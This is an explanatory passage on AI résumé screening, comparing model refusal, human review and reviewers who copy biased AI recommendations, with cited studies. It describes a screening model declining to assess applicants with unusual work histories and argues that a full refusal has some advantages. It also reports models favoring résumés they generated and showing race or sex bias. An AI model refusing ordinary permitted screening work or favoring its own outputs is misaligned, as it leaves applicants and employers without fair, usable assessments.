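Language models could create a similar problem by favoring their own writing. In an experiment with more than 2,200 résumés, models rated résumés they had generated above equally good ones written by people or other models (University of Maryland, 2026). If most employers used the same model, applicants who wrote their own résumés would be at a disadvantage with all of those employers. If the model preferred applicants of a particular race or sex, as many current models do, other applicants would be at a disadvantage with all of those employers too.

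If the model refused and employers' own recruiters took over, recruiters at different employers would probably make different mistakes, so an applicant underrated by one employer might succeed at another. But if the model declines to assess anyone with an unusual work history, those applicants will face the same obstacle at every employer that uses it.

A refusal can also spare applicants a decision that nobody can explain. In an article about their study, Bommasani and colleagues warn that AI screening tools are widely used and highly consequential, yet opaque to the public. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, lists explanations, job relevance and respectful treatment among the things by which applicants judge a selection procedure.

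A recruiter can give a reason that an applicant can challenge, but it may not be the real one. Avery and colleagues found that recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and that an applicant's first answer influenced how recruiters scored the later answers. A recruiter is unlikely to tell an applicant that the time of day affected the score.

### Whether reviewers correct a model or follow it

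Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer catches the model's mistakes. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI that favored applicants of certain races. Participants' choices showed little bias without recommendations, according to the University of Washington, but mirrored the AI's preferences when its recommendations were biased. A TechRepublic headline says recruiters followed the biased recommendations 90% of the time.

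This was a laboratory experiment, and a real recruiter who has to work with the person hired may be more careful. The experiment also used AI-written résumés (University of Washington, 2025). Still, the results give reason to doubt rules that rely on human sign-off. The Senate's version of Colorado's law excludes reviewers who default to the software's output from its definition of meaningful review, but an employer may struggle to tell when that is happening.

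In other settings, people give models too little weight. Jabarian and Henkel cite studies in which people underused AI predictions in radiology and fact-checking, and others in which judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations. In their own experiment, when the AI had conducted the interview, recruiters gave less weight to interview scores and more to applicants' language tests.

Overrides, however frequent, improve decisions only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases the recruiter reverses. Model A is wrong about 60 of the 300 applicants. If a recruiter reversed 30 of its 300 judgments at random, about 6 reversals would correct a mistake and about 24 would create one.

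A full refusal therefore has one advantage over the cheaper kind of deferral, in which a recruiter sees the model's ranking before signing off. Recruiters who never see the ranking can't copy its bias, although they also lose whatever the model got right. An employer might keep some of both benefits by having recruiters record their own judgments before they see the model's. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes simulations in which combining human and AI screening produced the best overall results. Combining them adds little, however, if the human copies the AI.
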